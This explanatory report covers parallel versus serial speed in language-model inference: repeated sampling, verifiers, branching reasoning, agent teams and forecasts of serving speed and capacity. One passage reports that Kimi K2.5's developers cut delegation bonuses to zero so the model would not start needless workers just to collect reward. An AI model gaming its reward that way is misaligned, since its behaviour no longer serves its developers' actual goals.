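When nobody knows in advance how to divide a task, separate copies of a model tend to repeat each other's work. In *Share More, Search Less*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 64 copies of a small reasoning model on the same competition problems and recorded each intermediate finding. As the copies went on, more and more of their findings repeated those of another copy. Starting new attempts with most of the pooled findings cut their average length from about 26,700 tokens to under 12,000. This test is optimistic because the findings came from a search that had already happened.

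In Wang and colleagues' practical method, the model extracts findings from every branch at regular intervals, removes duplicates and adds the rest to all the branches' prompts. For the same waiting time, this was more accurate than running independent copies. On one set of problems, individual branches were right 58% of the time when sharing began after new findings had become scarce, compared with 53% when it began almost immediately. The researchers suggest that early sharing makes the branches explore fewer approaches.

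In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that some problems can't be divided at all. They use Sudoku as an example. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard puzzle nobody can settle one blank without working through a long chain of consequences for the others. They also point out that a model that answers in a single forward pass is equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth, so making it wider can't help with problems that need more sequential steps than that depth allows.

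In reply to the objection that machine learning works by finding shortcuts, Liu and colleagues argue that some sequence of steps remains even after a model uses whatever shortcuts exist. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how long that sequence is for an ordinary question. Current models probably write far more than the minimum, since newer models have reached the same FrontierMath score as older ones with a fraction of the tokens, so shortening the reasoning may save more time than splitting it into parallel parts.

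### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the most that parallel work can save when part of a task has to happen in sequence. If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is the number of workers, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a task takes one worker 100 minutes and 20% of it must be done in sequence. Ten workers need 20 minutes for that part and 80/10 = 8 minutes for the rest. The total is 28 minutes, a 3.6-fold speedup. With a hundred workers, the total is 20.8 minutes. No number of workers can get it below 20, so the speedup never exceeds five.

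| Share done in sequence | 10 workers | 100 workers | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

Higher serial speed shortens both parts of the task, so the speedup from it has no such ceiling. If every worker generated text twice as fast, the 28 minutes would become 14.

The law overestimates the speedup because it leaves out coordination. Suppose each worker adds one minute of planning and checking to the 100-minute task. Nine workers now finish in about 38 minutes, but forty take 62. Erdil's formula for splitting a model across chips has a best group size for much the same reason.

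### Repeated sampling

A simple way to use many copies is to give them all the whole problem. In repeated sampling, a model makes N independent attempts, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that they differ. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct, known as coverage, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At a 10% success rate, 50 attempts include a correct answer 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5% of the time.

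How much time parallel copies save depends on how many attempts a single copy would need. A single copy that keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer needs ten attempts on average. Fifty copies working at once will probably finish in about the time of one attempt, so the user waits roughly a tenth as long but pays for five times as many attempts. If the model nearly always succeeds on its first try, extra copies save almost no time.

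The formula also applies only to one problem at a time. Suppose half the problems in a set have a 10% success rate per attempt and the other half 0.1%. Using the average rate of about 5%, the formula predicts that 50 attempts at each problem will solve 93% of them. The true figure is 52%, because very few of the harder problems are solved.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early measurements. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. With five attempts per bug, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% at a total cost of $10.80, while GPT-4o fixed 24.0% with one attempt per bug and cost $39.

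Across many models and tasks, coverage after k attempts roughly followed the curve

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are fitted numbers, both negative. This curve rises much more slowly than the formula for a single problem, as one would expect when difficulty varies widely. It didn't fit every case, and on one set of formal mathematics problems it fitted poorly.

### Picking out the right answer

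SWE-bench comes with tests that show whether a bug is fixed, so any correct attempt counts. Most questions have no such tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama 3 8B from 82.9% to 98.4% by going from 100 to 10,000 attempts. They then tried picking out the right answers by majority vote and with reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. The largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

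A majority vote chooses the most common final answer, so if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose it. A learned judge can fail because it accepts some wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this weakness using the rates at which a judge accepts right and wrong answers. Suppose it accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If 10% of 1,000 attempts are right, it accepts 90 right answers and 45 wrong ones. An accepted answer therefore has a two-thirds chance of being right, however many attempts the model makes.

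The ceiling is much lower for harder problems. If only 1% of attempts are right, the same checker accepts 9 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only 15% of accepted answers are right. An imperfect checker therefore does worst on the problems that need the most attempts. Asking the same checker several times and taking the majority verdict may not help, because this reinforces its usual mistakes.

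Better judges can recover a good part of the loss. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined up to 33 language-model judges and reward models, giving more weight to those that seemed most accurate. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, their method averaged 87.7% on a group of reasoning and mathematics tests, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model. The method improved on majority voting by 13.5%.

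Checking answers this way can take a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite earlier work in which beating a majority vote took 10 to 128 times as much computation per question. They trained one small judge to imitate the whole group, which kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

Judges may also transfer poorly to new kinds of problem. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a small model was right 52% of the time with one attempt on easy and medium geometry problems, while 16 attempts included a right answer for 90% of the problems. On an older set of hard problems, a learned method for choosing among attempts closed 29% of the gap between majority voting and always picking a right answer when there was one, but it closed only 13% on a newer hard set.

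Repeated sampling is therefore most useful where a computer can check the result. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) lists code execution, tests and proof checking among the signals that can identify a good answer. It also notes that a checker for finished answers may not help choose between unfinished ones. For example, a program that verifies complete proofs can identify a valid one among a thousand attempts, but it can't necessarily identify which half-written proof a model should continue.

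### Reasoning that branches and merges

Several groups have trained models to divide their own reasoning. In *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons normally until it identifies parts it can work on separately, then writes a short outline of each. The serving software starts one request per outline and runs the requests in parallel. Each request generates its branch of the reasoning without access to the others' text. When all the branches finish, the software joins their text and the model continues from there.

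Lian and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. They first used GPT-5 to rewrite 959 of Qwen's solutions in the branching format, then trained Qwen on about 17,500 of its own correct branching solutions. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with a small bonus for correct answers that also shortened the longest path. They compared the resulting model with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to reason in sequence. The table shows the number of tokens that have to come one after another.

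| Benchmark | Tokens in sequence, ordinary | Tokens in sequence, branching | Average speedup | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19,400 | 16,900 | 1.14× | 78.3% | 79.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 24,600 | 24,000 | 1.03× | 61.6% | 60.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 13,800 | 12,000 | 1.16× | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| MATH500 | 7,200 | 6,400 | 1.23× | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Minerva Math | 10,600 | 7,300 | 1.53× | 43.9% | 43.7% |
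| OlympiadBench | 15,200 | 12,800 | 1.21× | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| Average | 15,100 | 13,200 | 1.22× | 72.2% | 71.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but in most cases sequence length didn't either. AIME 2025, the set with the longest solutions, gained only 3%. Results varied widely between problems, and one in Minerva Math ran 3.6 times as fast. Lian and colleagues attribute the limits to the sequential part of the reasoning, uneven branches and the work of coordinating them, and note that Amdahl's law predicts this.

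On 50 problems from MATH500, spreading the branches over four chips cut the average time from 162 to 142 seconds, a 1.14-fold speedup that took 3.5 times as much chip time. A busy provider could use less chip time by batching the branches with other users' requests. The increase in chip time would then be closer to the increase in tokens, which was only about 9% on AIME 2024.

*Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) trains a model to branch without examples from a stronger one, and also found faster inference. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) instead tries to reduce the waste in repeated sampling. The model first writes one solution, then starts new attempts from points where it was unsure, so that they share the earlier text. This matched the accuracy of fully separate attempts with 7% to 30% fewer tokens and 38% to 57% less running time. These savings are for a whole group of attempts, so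 a single answer doesn't necessarily arrive sooner.

### Teams of agents

Agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools, seem easier to divide. A program consists of separate files, and a research question may need twenty separate searches. *Agents running in parallel get there faster* argues that dividing such tasks among agents can save time, but acknowledges that dividing a complex task is as hard for agents as for human managers.

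Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested how far Amdahl's law applies to teams of language models. They gave one to five copies of the same model 20 small programming jobs and varied how many of the jobs depended on others. The law limits five agents to 3.6 times the speed of one when 90% of the work is parallel, 1.7 times when half is, and 1.2 times when a fifth is.

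Real teams usually did worse than that. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the median speedup across all tests was 1.36. When the agents chose their own jobs, it was 0.88, so a typical team took longer than one agent working alone. Agents overwrote each other's files and started jobs before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

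Self-organising teams had the advantage of spending less time waiting for the slowest member, because a fast agent could pick up unfinished jobs. Waste was clearest when preassigned teams worked on mostly sequential jobs, where they used 5.8 times as many tokens on average for a 1.13-fold speedup.

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, trace the disappointing speed of many teams to two costs that a single agent avoids. Workers have to rediscover things that the lead agent already knows, and somebody has to reconcile their results afterwards. Dividing the work saves time only if

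slowest part + rediscovery + reconciling < sum of all the parts

Suppose a task has four parts that would take one agent 9, 5, 4 and 2 minutes, or 20 in total. Workers running in parallel need at least 9 minutes. If rediscovery adds 4 minutes and reconciling adds 5, the team finishes in 18. If reconciling adds 8 instead, the team takes 21 minutes, and one agent would have been faster. Adding workers doesn't help in either case, because the longest part still takes 9 minutes. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) likewise notes that the speed of research agents depends on the longest branch.

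SquidAgent reduces both kinds of overhead. Each worker starts with a copy of the lead agent's conversation, and the lead agent writes down shared conventions before the work begins. The system divides a group of parts only when the expected saving is large enough. It estimates the saving in tokens because models predict time poorly. Their predictions of how many tokens a part would need had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the actual counts, compared with 0.16 for their predictions of how long it would take.

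Lin and colleagues compared SquidAgent with other systems on nine large writing and programming jobs. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| System | Finished words per second | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| SquidAgent | 38.1 | 98% |
| AgentConductor (team) | 19.2 | 82% |
| Claude Code (one agent) | 17.2 | 97% |
| MacNet (team) | 15.9 | 62% |
| Flow (team) | 13.4 | 81% |

SquidAgent finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code on average. Two of the three other teams were slower than the single agent, and all three produced worse work. On four of the jobs, SquidAgent's output per second fell by 32% when it ran every eligible group of parts in parallel instead of choosing when to divide the work. These results may overstate SquidAgent's performance, because Lin and colleagues designed the jobs, took the threshold for dividing work from a test on one of them, and had another Claude model grade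 the results.

Results vary more in other programming tests. In 600 trials, *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) found that parallel agents were up to 21% faster than a single agent on some tasks and up to 39% slower on others. On complex tasks they also wrote 82% to 189% more code, which alone could cancel the gain from working in parallel.

Running more agents at once doesn't reliably save more time either. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as lead agents on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 kept the most workers busy at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The models were weakest at combining the workers' results. The benchmark may also overstate the time saved, because it compared each team with the same subtasks done one after another, and a single agent might not have needed all of them.

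Kimi K2.5's developers trained it to delegate. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), its lead agent earned extra reward for real speedups over serial work and for ensuring that every worker finished. The developers reduced both bonuses to zero during training so that the model wouldn't start needless workers to collect them. They haven't published enough detail for others to repeat the experiment.

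Giving several agents the same text also raises the cost. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) cites measurements in which five agents reviewing code used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run. Between 29% and 38% of those tokens were context that the agents receiving it never acted on.

Some of the strongest evidence for teams of agents concerns accuracy rather than time. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) found that a team with a lead agent did 80.9% better than one agent on financial analysis, where different agents can study revenue, costs and competitors separately. On a planning task whose steps had to be done in order, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

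Their blog post predicted that smarter models would increase the need for teams. The final study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. Across 260 configurations with equal computing budgets, the best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. If a single agent performed above a certain level, adding more was unlikely to improve the result. On two further benchmarks, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of cases. As models improve, speed may therefore become the main reason to use a team.

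Agentic tasks are easier to split than single answers when they consist of separate files or searches and someone plans the split well. The gains are still far from proportional to the number of agents, and a task whose steps must run in order gains almost nothing.

### What a very large parallel workforce could do

In his 2023 forecast for the language models of 2030, Steinhardt expected the greatest effect on tasks that people can divide in advance into parts that models do reliably, or that have clear, automatic feedback. The tasks also had to suit the models' skills and need only data that is quick to collect. His main example was mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Another was the part of social science that consists of finding and labelling large amounts of data, which is easy to divide.

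Later experiments broadly support the condition, but automatic feedback doesn't make a task parallel. A proof checker can confirm each step as soon as a model writes it, yet the model still has to find the steps in order if the second uses the first.

Steinhardt also forecast that the developer of such a model could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed. Each copy would run five times as fast as a person, so the work would take 2.4 months. The researcher Rose Hadshar tried to make this number easier to grasp by converting it into people. The copies work around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, while a person who works 8 hours a day, 5 days a week and 50 weeks a year works 2,000. Doing the same work in 2.4 months would therefore take

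1.8 million × (8,760 / 2,000) / 0.2 ≈ 40 million people

That is more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers and close to Germany's labour force of 44 million. Hadshar also considered Steinhardt's estimate that the copies could do 2,500 years of learning in a day. By her figures, this is about a third of what all the world's PhD students do in a day and more than ten times what all AI researchers do. She concluded that such a system would not outwork humanity as a whole but could multiply the amount of research in a field.

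These comparisons measure the amount of work, not how soon a project would finish. One reader replied to Hadshar that extra working time might translate directly into results for a job like clearing rubble, but not for scientific breakthroughs. The same reader thought the copies might be better than people at learning, in which case the comparison would underestimate the copies' output.

The 1.8 million years are the combined thinking of 1.8 million copies, each doing one year's worth in 2.4 months, so the copies could finish 1.8 million unrelated one-year projects in that time. A single project that needs 1,000 years of work, 1% of it in sequence, would still take at least two years, because the sequential part would take ten years at human speed and each copy thinks five times as fast.

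## Published forecasts of serving speed and capacity

Steinhardt expected the language models of 2030 to think 5 times as fast as people. In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, models think at 30 to 50 times human speed during 2027. The forecasters use different figures for how fast people think, so their forecasts are further apart in tokens per second than in multiples of human speed. Steinhardt's forecast is 42 tokens per second, and the scenario's speeds are about 400 to 670. The strongest public models of October 2026 fall between the two, at 55 to 97.

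### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In June 2023 Steinhardt forecast the models of 2030 by extrapolating measured trends. His median speed was 5 times human thinking speed, with an even chance that the speed would be between 0.5 and 20 times. His median rose to 125 times if an operator paid five times as much per operation. He also estimated 1.8 million years of work, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million, based on the computing power used to train such a model.

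Steinhardt takes human thinking speed to be 380 words per minute. His Appendix A lists rates of about 160 words per minute for speaking, 300 for reading and 400 for following recorded speech. It also cites a study by Korba, which found that people think in flashes of words at about 380 words per minute, equivalent to about 4,200 if the thoughts were expanded into full sentences. Steinhardt chose 380 because most of these numbers cluster between 300 and 400. At four tokens to three words, 380 words per minute is 8.4 tokens per second. His median forecast is then 42 tokens per second, with a range of 4 to 169, and the fast version would generate about 1,050.

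Steinhardt's figure of 5 is a judgement about opposing trends. Bigger models run more slowly, while better software and hardware make them faster. For example, he estimated that spreading GPT-3 over 72 eight-chip machines would make it at least 30 times as fast as on one machine. He also expected companies to want models that write faster than people read, and thought the practical benefits of more speed would tail off at around 5 times human speed. After more than ten hours with the data, he was still very uncertain how these trends would balance, and he warned that his range was probably too narrow.

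One of his calculations suggested that hardware might make high speeds harder to reach cheaply. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a chip needs a tile of weights at least about C/M wide, where C is its operations per second and M its memory bandwidth. Reading a tile of that width takes time proportional to (C/M)²/M, so the best speed at full utilisation is proportional to

M³ / C²

Chip designers have raised computing speed (C) faster than memory bandwidth (M). By Steinhardt's figures, the ratio M³/C² fell twelvefold between the 80-gigabyte A100 and the H100. But he used 2,000 trillion operations per second for the H100, twice Erdil's figure. With Erdil's figure, the ratio fell only threefold.

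Steinhardt's estimate of 1.8 million years starts from GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations and one forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same amount of computation could run about 9 × 10¹¹ passes. At 500 tokens per minute, that is about 3,400 years of thought. For 2030, Steinhardt assumed 33,000 times as much training computation. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, a developer should divide extra computation evenly between a larger model and more training text, so the number of passes grows with the square root of training computation, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its training budget. Together these factors give 2.5 million years.

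Steinhardt then lowered the 180 to about 100 because developers may run out of good text. His factors (3,400 × 4 × 100) multiply to 1.4 million years, not 1.8 million, but this difference is small compared with the range, which spans a factor of 25.

### Scoring it in 2026

By Steinhardt's measure, the strongest models of October 2026 ran at 6.5 to 11.5 times human speed, above his median forecast and well inside his range. Speeds had already passed the median within months of the forecast, when GPT-4-1106-preview was released, though that model later slowed. In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI measured 30 to 35 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or roughly 4 to 7 times human speed. The forecast is for 2030, and larger models could still lower speeds before then.

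The score also depends on the assumed number of tokens per word. Steinhardt suspected that 1.5 or even 2 was more realistic than 1.33. At 2, his median becomes 63 tokens per second, and some of the October models are faster than that while others are slower.

GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark already reaches the 125-fold speed Steinhardt described, but it is a smaller model on specialised chips. Steinhardt claimed that an operator could make the same model 25 times as fast for five times the cost per token. At the average slope of the InferenceX example, a 25-fold increase in speed would raise the cost about a hundredfold. That estimate extends the slope beyond the measured range, and better links between chips could flatten it, but five times still looks far too low for the GPUs in that test. The likely reason, given by Erdil, is that the delays between chips don't shrink along with the tiles.

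Outsiders can't check Steinhardt's forecast of 1.8 million years of work, because the leading developers keep their training computation and model sizes secret, but a rough comparison is possible. Steinhardt assumed that a training run lasts at most 1.2 years, so the trainer's chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or about 13 million tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that Google was serving about 130 million output tokens per second by May 2026, ten times as many. Much of that was probably short search summaries from small models, so the total is weak evidence of how many copies of its best model Google could run.

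### AI 2027's copies and speeds

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own models to automate AI research. The speeds come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which assumes that the company uses 6% of its computing power to run these models, mostly on inference chips it designed itself. The model sizes are in "dense-equivalent" parameters, meaning the size of a dense model that would cost as much to run.

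| Quarter of 2027 | Model size | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Multiple of 10 words per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 17 |
| Second | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 22 |
| Third | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 27 |
| Fourth | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 32 |

The last column uses the scenario's own human baseline. A chart in AI 2027 puts human thinking speed at 10 words per second, and Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second. Some people quote this baseline as 13 tokens per second, converting at four tokens to three words. The scenario's baseline is nearly 60% higher than Steinhardt's, so its "30 times human speed" would be 47 times human speed by his baseline.

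The scenario's text differs from the table, giving 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed in March 2027 and 300,000 at 50 times in September. Total output is nearly the same, though more of it comes from speed than in the table. Multiplying copies by speed gives 80 million tokens per second in March, against 69 million in Dean's first quarter, and 200 million in September, against 180 million in the third. Dean's summary is harder to reconcile with the table, because it has about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of the year, which is 2.6 times the output in the table's last row.

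Dean estimated the trade-off between the number of copies and their speed by working out two extremes. Suppose the company has 1,000 of its future chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. At 4 bits per weight, a 10-trillion-parameter model fills 5 terabytes, which leaves room on one chip for the caches of 440 requests of 20,000 tokens each. Each pass reads 16 terabytes and takes 22 milliseconds, so the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. At the other extreme, each group of ten chips shares one model and serves only ten requests, so the 1,000 chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second.

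A 30-fold gain in speed therefore reduces the number of copies 440-fold, compared with 164-fold under Steinhardt's rule. Dean's estimate is probably still too optimistic at the highest speeds, because he assumes that communication between chips causes no delay. The model in the example has 250 layers, so at 1,350 tokens per second each layer gets 3 microseconds, less than half the time Erdil allows for a single all-reduce between H100s. However, Dean's hypothetical chip is the size of 60 H100s, so many exchanges would stay inside it, and speculative decoding would also relax the limit. At 230 tokens per second, each layer gets 17 microseconds, which is much more plausible.

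The first of these quarters has not begun. When it does, the speeds of publicly available models will be a poor test of the forecast, because OpenBrain uses its models internally and can choose a faster, more expensive setup than a company selling tokens to the public.

The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates for the scenario's milestones, first to later years and then to earlier ones. The notes added to AI 2027 in July and December 2025 concern the timing of milestones and do not change the speeds. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a model that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later date would, if anything, make a given speed easier to reach, since chips would have longer to improve.

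### Why serial speed matters for automated research

These forecasters care about speed because research is partly sequential, with one result determining which experiment comes next. Extra copies of a model can follow more leads at once, but they don't make any single line of reasoning faster.

Experiments take time too. Suppose a project consists of 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for experiments, all in sequence. A model that thinks 5 times as fast as a person finishes in 52 days. A model that thinks 125 times as fast as a person finishes in 40.5 days, so the additional 25-fold speedup shortens the project by less than a quarter.

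AI 2027 accounts for this limit. In its notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the 200,000 copies in March work as about 50,000 coders, since each coder uses four copies on average. They all run at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only 4 times as fast as before because coding is just one of the constraints on research. By September, progress is 50 times as fast. The number of copies grows by half and their speed by two-thirds over those six months, which can't explain most of the increase. The rest has to come from better judgement about what to try, so the scenario's pace depends more on that assumption than on its tokens per second.

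In the last quarter of Dean's forecast, the underlying table has research going 2,000 times as fast while each copy thinks about 32 times as fast as a person. If the research still needed the same chain of thoughts, it could go at most 32 times as fast, so a factor of 2,000 requires models that skip nearly all the steps a person would take. Later in the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose an average of 200 times human speed, so that six months amount to a century of history for a community of models. On the scenario's baseline, that is about 2,700 tokens per second, faster than any service on Artificial Analysis' October leaderboard.

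Human supervision could become another bottleneck. Steinhardt guessed that the models of 2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before somebody had to correct or restart them. If "several days" means three eight-hour days, a model would need attention about every 5 hours at 5 times human speed and every 12 minutes at 125 times. An operator who paid for the extra speed would lose much of it while the model waited for a reviewer.

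### How many tokens the world can produce

Copies and speed both come out of the same stock of chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so total capacity was higher. The calculation for short requests, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, goes roughly as follows:

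1. A rack of 72 GB200s serves a batch of B requests. The arithmetic for the whole batch takes 1.5B milliseconds, and reading the memory takes 869 + 0.5B.
2. The two are equal at about 869 requests, the critical batch size, where the rack reaches its limit of about 670,000 output tokens per second.
3. Epoch AI's fit to InferenceX runs brings this down to about 400,000.
4. The 27,000 racks of GB200s then produce about 11 billion tokens per second, and 21,000 racks of the stronger GB300 bring the total to 20 billion.

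Epoch AI also required that each user receive at least 35 tokens per second, its rough guess at the slowest speed people find acceptable.

The range is wide because Epoch AI repeated the calculation for longer prompts, which take more arithmetic to process and leave less memory for other requests.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output together |
|---|---|---|
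| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The last column multiplies Epoch AI's results by the total length of each request. Measured that way, the estimates differ by less than a factor of three, so most of the 40-fold range comes from differences in how many input tokens the chips process for each token they generate. The lowest figure is also too low for agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, whereas most of an agent's input can come from a cache.

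The demand estimate, 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, is much less solid. Epoch AI assumed that 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers use AI daily, and that they all use it as heavily as staff at two large companies. The lower figure is based on Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day if input outnumbers output 25 to 1. The upper figure is based on reports that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. Typical spending may be lower than that limit, and most engineers work at neither company, but the estimate also leaves out everyone who isn't a software engineer.

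Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with total arithmetic speed, and infers from token counts at Google and across the industry that demand grows tenfold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold a year. If supply started at 20 billion and demand at 200 million, demand would need more than four years to catch up. If supply started at 500 million and demand at 4 billion, demand was already eight times supply. The estimates therefore support Epoch AI's warning of a coming "compute crunch" but give little indication of when it would arrive.

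A newer estimate has supply growing faster. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while its raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The analysis uses an index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that compares chips by their arithmetic speed, their memory and the links between them. If supply grows at that rate, the four years in the first case become nearly six.

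The evidence from prices is also inconclusive. Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would make tokens from large models more expensive and push everyday users towards smaller models, and it noted that Anthropic had already cut usage quotas at peak hours. GPU rental prices rose during 2026, but the prices businesses paid per token fell.

Capacity can also be expressed as a number of AI agents. An Epoch AI report, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

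### How fast could models possibly go?

Gwern thinks all of these speeds are far below what physics allows. In the Cerebras demonstration, a Llama model running at 1,500 tokens per second completed a programming task in about 1,500 milliseconds. Gwern suggests that combining every available improvement might reduce this to 10 milliseconds.

At 1,500 tokens per second, a model generates about 2,250 tokens in 1,500 milliseconds and 15 in 10 milliseconds. Besides faster token generation, Gwern proposes programming languages designed for models, with huge standard libraries and a large vocabulary, so that a whole program fits in a few tokens. Training could compress long written reasoning into a few forward passes. A model could also plan for a user's likely answers while it waits for the real one. The hardware proposals include merging several layers into one wide layer, wiring the weights into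 the chip, and running the circuits at much higher clock speeds in a bath of coolant.

Several of these ideas already work separately, including low-precision weights, small models trained on the answers of large ones, and chips with built-in weights. Their gains may not multiply, because shrinking a model and shortening its reasoning both tend to reduce accuracy. Gwern imagines a model "halved repeatedly a dozen times". If that refers to its size, a model with 70 billion parameters would shrink to 17 million, a quarter of the size of the smallest Pythia model that McKinney tested. Gwern suggests recovering some quality by running ten copies and picking the best answer, but that requires a good way to pick. Gwern makes a fair case that no known physical law prevents this, but offers no working system to show that a model so small and fast could still write useful programs.

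Even Gwern doubts that anyone would ever need complicated programs in milliseconds. The best examples of demand come from contests, where, unlike in most work, being slightly faster than the opponent can decide the outcome. A trading firm that is a nanosecond ahead may win most of the trades, and a robot hand with a fast camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by reacting to the other player's move.

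Steinhardt's reason for expecting little demand beyond 5 times human speed has held up less well. Reading speed limits demand only when someone reads the output. Users never see most of the text a reasoning model writes, so they would benefit from every increase in speed. Companies also sell fast modes, which suggests there is demand for them.

The limited supply of chips is a stronger reason for doubt. Fast service lowers each chip's total output, so in a shortage like the one Epoch AI describes, a provider that doubles one customer's speed has to turn others away and would need to charge enough to make up for the lost sales. This is a reason to expect very fast service to remain a premium product while chips are scarce, even if the hardware for it exists.

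### Words per minute as a measure of thought

Every multiple of human speed in these forecasts depends on which human rate is used. The table compares a model that generates 80 tokens per second, roughly the speed of Gemini 4 Carbon, with each candidate human rate, assuming four tokens for every three words.

| Human rate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Model's speed relative to a person |
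|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 22× |
| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 12× |
| Thinking in flashes of words (Steinhardt) | 380 | 8.4 | 9.5× |
| Thinking (AI 2027) | 600 | 13.3 | 6× |
| Thinking, expanded into full sentences | 4,200 | 93 | 0.9× |

The last row deserves more attention than Steinhardt gave it. Models mostly reason in written sentences, so the expanded rate is arguably the closer match, and by that measure this model thinks slightly more slowly than a person. The cluster between 300 and 400 doesn't lend much support to the figure of 380 either, because the rates for reading and listening measure how fast people take words in. Models take words in during prefill, and the two H100s in the earlier example process a prompt about 4,000 times as fast as a person would read it.

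Steinhardt acknowledged that the comparison is inexact. Models write code and arguments with references as fast as they write small talk, which no person can do, but they also tend to use more words than a person would to say the same thing.

A better reason for doubt is that GPT-6 Astra takes six times as long to reach a conclusion at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, even though it produces almost the same number of words per minute.

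Meta's token use is similarly hard to interpret. A person thinking at 500 tokens per minute for eight hours produces 240,000 tokens. At that rate, a million output tokens a day per employee would give each of Meta's 85,000 employees the equivalent of four extra full-time colleagues, but nobody has reported a change on that scale in how much work the company gets done. Much of the text was presumably routine code, failed attempts and reasoning that a person would have skipped. Comparing how long people and models take to produce acceptable work on the same tasks would avoid counting this excess text, though the ratio of their speeds would differ for each kind of task.

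## How to build a forecast of serving speed

This example forecasts how fast the strongest public model will write for one user, at its standard price, in December 2028. The rough inputs below give about 70 tokens per second, with an 80% range from 28 to 180. The largest source of uncertainty is the size of the models that companies will be selling by then.

### Choosing what to forecast

In October 2026 the three highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard were within two points of each other and ran at 79, 83 and 97 tokens per second. A small change in the ranking could therefore move "the speed of the strongest model" by about a fifth. The median speed of the three leading companies' best models would be a steadier quantity to forecast.

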